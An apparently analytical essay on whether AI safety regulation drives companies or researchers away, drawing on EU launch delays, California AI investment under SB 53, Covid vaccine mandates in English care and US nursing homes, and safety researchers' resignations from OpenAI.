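Delays are much more common than departures. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts, and launched it in March 2025. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for about five months after their American launch and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

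None of these delays was over an AI safety standard. The companies blamed privacy and competition rules, and all three products had reached Europe before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Still, the cases show that a large firm will keep a product out of a market of 450 million people for months when it dislikes the rules there or is unsure what they mean, though it usually releases the product there later.

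Delays like these can't show how much regulation costs, because only the company knows its reasons, and it may gain by blaming the regulator. Apple was also arguing with the EU about how to apply the competition law. Lists of delayed products also leave out those that arrived on time. A better test would compare the European and American release dates of each developer's models before and after August 2025, and separate the effects of the Act's safety duties from those of its copyright rules, though even then a two-week gap could have many causes.

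#### California's share of AI investment

An August report cited by the Los Angeles Times found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. These are two of the few companies that SB 53 covers, so there is no sign here of investors avoiding them, as they might if the law were driving AI companies out of the state.

The newspaper's comparison with the rest of the country is inconsistent, however. It describes the $366 billion as about 90% of all American venture capital, but also as three times the total for the other states combined, which would make it 75%. Leaving out Anthropic and OpenAI would lower California's share to about 82% or 60%, so most of the money went to California either way.

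That doesn't prove SB 53 was harmless. The article gives no figure for the years before the law, so California's share may have fallen. Investors could also have put in more without the law, and AI investment has grown so fast that a small loss wouldn't be visible. A large effect is unlikely because the law's duties are modest.

Relocation wouldn't help a developer much, because lawyers read the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still have to publish its safety framework unless it stopped serving Californians, which no large developer seems to have done. A state that taxed or inspected offices would have more reason to worry about companies leaving, though randomised inspections by California's workplace safety agency had no detectable effect on jobs. Companies have reacted to other mandates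 in ways less visible than moving. Audit rules led some American firms to stay small, and French labour laws discouraged minor innovations.

### Vaccination mandates and workers who could quit

Workers can escape a mandate on staff by changing jobs more easily than firms can escape a mandate by moving. In 2021 several governments required care workers to get vaccinated against Covid-19 or lose their jobs. Economists could measure the staff losses from this safety standard by comparing places that adopted it with similar places that didn't.

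#### English care homes

England announced its Covid-19 vaccine mandate for staff in care homes for the elderly on 16 June 2021 and enforced it from 11 November. Workers could get a medical exemption, but not one for conscience or prior infection. Girma and Paton, in *Covid-19 vaccines as a condition of employment*, compared these homes with other English social care, which the mandate generally didn't cover, and with care homes in Wales, which had no mandate. They used the unaffected areas to build a comparison that had followed the same trend as the English homes before the announcement.

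The share of unvaccinated staff fell from about 16% to 4%. Girma and Paton estimate that it would have fallen to between 10% and 13% without the mandate. In a workforce of about 460,000, that difference amounts to 28,000 to 41,000 fewer unvaccinated staff. But the mandate also left the homes with 14,000 to 18,000 fewer workers in total.

Assuming that almost everyone who left was unvaccinated, these figures give a rough ratio of workers who complied to workers who left. Just after the final deadline, the homes had lost about 16,000 staff. Subtracting them from the fall in unvaccinated staff leaves 12,000 to 25,000 additional vaccinated workers:

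28,000 − 16,000 = 12,000

41,000 − 16,000 = 25,000

Dividing by 16,000 gives between 0.75 and 1.6 additional vaccinated workers for each job lost.

The number of existing workers who complied for each one who quit was probably lower, because some of the vaccinated workers were new recruits who replaced leavers. If the homes hired 5,000 replacements, for example, then 21,000 people left, not 16,000, and only 7,000 to 20,000 existing workers complied. The ratio would then be 0.3 to 0.95, meaning that more workers quit than complied.

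The British government expected that care homes might have to replace about 37,000 workers, and it assumed they could replace the vast majority. This assumption was too optimistic, especially where unemployment was low, because care workers there could find other jobs and employers struggled to recruit. In Birmingham, where unemployment was about twice the national average, the estimated staff loss was 1.4 percentage points smaller than in an average area, and the mandate raised vaccination more.

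Some of the staff losses persisted after the government abolished the mandate in March 2022. In June the homes still had about 2% fewer staff than before the announcement, and 4% fewer if agency workers are left out. Girma and Paton also found no evidence that the mandate had reduced deaths among residents, which was its purpose, though their estimates for deaths are too uncertain to rule out a benefit.

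#### American nursing homes

*Association of State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates With Staff Vaccination Coverage* (McGarry, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) covers nursing homes in 38 states. Eight states had a strict mandate, four had a mandate that let workers choose regular testing instead, and 26 had none.

Strict vaccine mandates raised the share of vaccinated staff by 6.9 percentage points ten weeks or more after they were announced, compared with states that had no mandate, though the uncertainty range runs from slightly below zero to almost 14 points. Mandates that let workers choose testing instead raised the share by only 3.1 points, which suggests that an easy alternative weakens a mandate considerably. Strict mandates raised the share by 14.3 points in Republican-leaning counties, where fewer staff had been vaccinated at the start.

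The researchers detected no increase in staff shortages. *Measures to Prevent and Control COVID-19 in Skilled Nursing Facilities*, a later review of research on American nursing homes, concludes that state and federal mandates raised vaccination rates by several percentage points without much effect on staffing.

McGarry and colleagues' study has no count of workers who left, so its figures can't be used to calculate the ratio of workers who complied to workers who quit. By mid-November 2021, 95.2% of staff in the states with strict mandates had been vaccinated, compared with an expected 88.3% without the mandates. In a group of 1,000 workers, that means 883 would have been vaccinated anyway. The share would rise to 95.2% if 69 more workers got the vaccine and nobody quit. It would also rise to 95.2% if nobody complied and 73 unvaccinated workers quit, because 883 of the remaining 927 would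 be vaccinated.

The absence of new shortages makes the second possibility unlikely, but it's weak evidence against a loss like England's 3–4%. Each week, nursing homes reported only whether they were short of staff, so a home that was already short would give the same answer after losing two more nurses. Homes may also have been reluctant to report a shortage because regulators could then cite them for a deficiency.

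#### Why do the results differ?

| Rule | Effect on vaccination | Effect on staff | Workers who complied for each who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English care homes | 28,000–41,000 fewer unvaccinated staff | 14,000–18,000 fewer staff | At most about 0.75 to 1.6 |
| US nursing homes, strict state mandates | Up 6.9 percentage points | No increase detected in reported shortages | Unknown, since nobody counted leavers |
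| US nursing homes, mandates with a testing option | Up 3.1 percentage points | No increase detected in reported shortages | Unknown, since nobody counted leavers |
| US rule for employers of 100 or more | Blocked in court | Blocked in court | None to calculate |

Much of the difference between England and the United States may come from measurement, since Girma and Paton used weekly headcounts and McGarry and colleagues used answers to a yes-or-no question. The rules also differed. American states could allow religious exemptions, which let some opponents keep their jobs. English care workers could move to social care jobs the mandate didn't cover, whereas Americans who left a nursing home for a hospital might well have faced another mandate there.

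The largest American Covid vaccination mandate produced no results. In November 2021 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration told employers with at least 100 staff to require them to be vaccinated or to wear masks and test weekly. The rule would have covered about 84 million workers. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three, reasoning that Congress had authorised the agency to regulate dangers at work but not public health in general. The agency withdrew the rule later that month.

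The court's reasoning is more useful for AI policy than any evidence the rule might have produced about staffing, because a federal agency that tried to impose safety tests on AI developers under a broad, old statute could lose on the same grounds, however large the firms it covered. On the same day, the court allowed a separate mandate for health workers because it judged that Congress had given the health department enough authority.

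#### What doesn't transfer to AI safety rules

The ratios above shouldn't be applied to AI developers, because the share of staff who quit over a vaccine probably doesn't predict how many would quit over a testing rule. Some people would rather lose their job than comply with a mandate that applies to their own body. A law that requires OpenAI to run a cyber test applies to the company, and although researchers may find the test tedious or have to wait for its results, they are unlikely to object to it on grounds of conscience.

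Many care jobs require no formal qualifications, so a care home can replace a leaver fairly quickly if local people need work. A frontier AI developer might take months to replace a leading researcher, and losing a few could matter more than losing 3% of its staff overall.

Staff losses in England were highest where other jobs were easiest to find, and the same may be true of AI firms. AI researchers have plenty of offers, and California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But a researcher who left OpenAI for Google because of SB 53 would find the same law there, and could escape it only by joining a developer below the revenue threshold or leaving frontier AI. A rule gives people little reason to move if it covers most of the attractive employers.

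The English study also shows why a regulator shouldn't judge a mandate by compliance alone. The rule greatly reduced the number of unvaccinated staff but had no detectable effect on deaths. An AI law could likewise get every developer to run a required test without making any model safer.

### Do AI researchers leave over mandates, or over weak safety?

It would be hard to measure yet whether AI safety laws drive researchers away. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect, and none of them requires much of individual researchers. A researcher who left because of the paperwork would also have little reason to say so.

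Some staff have publicly supported mandates, though. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Newsom in a letter to sign SB 1047, the bill that OpenAI opposed. In August 2026 Anthropic said that many of its employees, including some senior leaders, had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. The signers may be far more worried than their colleagues, but it would be surprising if many researchers asked for rules they would quit over.

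Several researchers have resigned because they thought their employer was doing too little about safety. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, left the same spring because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. By his count, about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of very advanced AI, and about 16 were left by August 2024.

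He is a critic, and his count covers one company in one year. It includes people who may have left for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer. Still, he describes the loss of nearly half of a specialist group, far more than anyone has linked to a safety law.

Such departures don't necessarily reduce the industry's capacity for safety work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued similar research there. But the departures take experienced people away from the company whose safety worried them most, and leave it with fewer staff who might object to a rushed release. Staff concerns can affect releases, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

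A mandate might help developers keep safety researchers. A researcher who is losing an argument about delaying a launch for testing has a stronger case if the law requires the test, and less reason to conclude that resigning is the only way to be heard. This would work only if the mandate required something specific, because a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards wouldn't settle the argument. A mandate could also drive researchers away if they spent their time on compliance documents instead of research. Surveys of researchers who leave frontier developers could show which effect is stronger, especially if somebody independent ran them before and after the Illinois audits begin in 2028.
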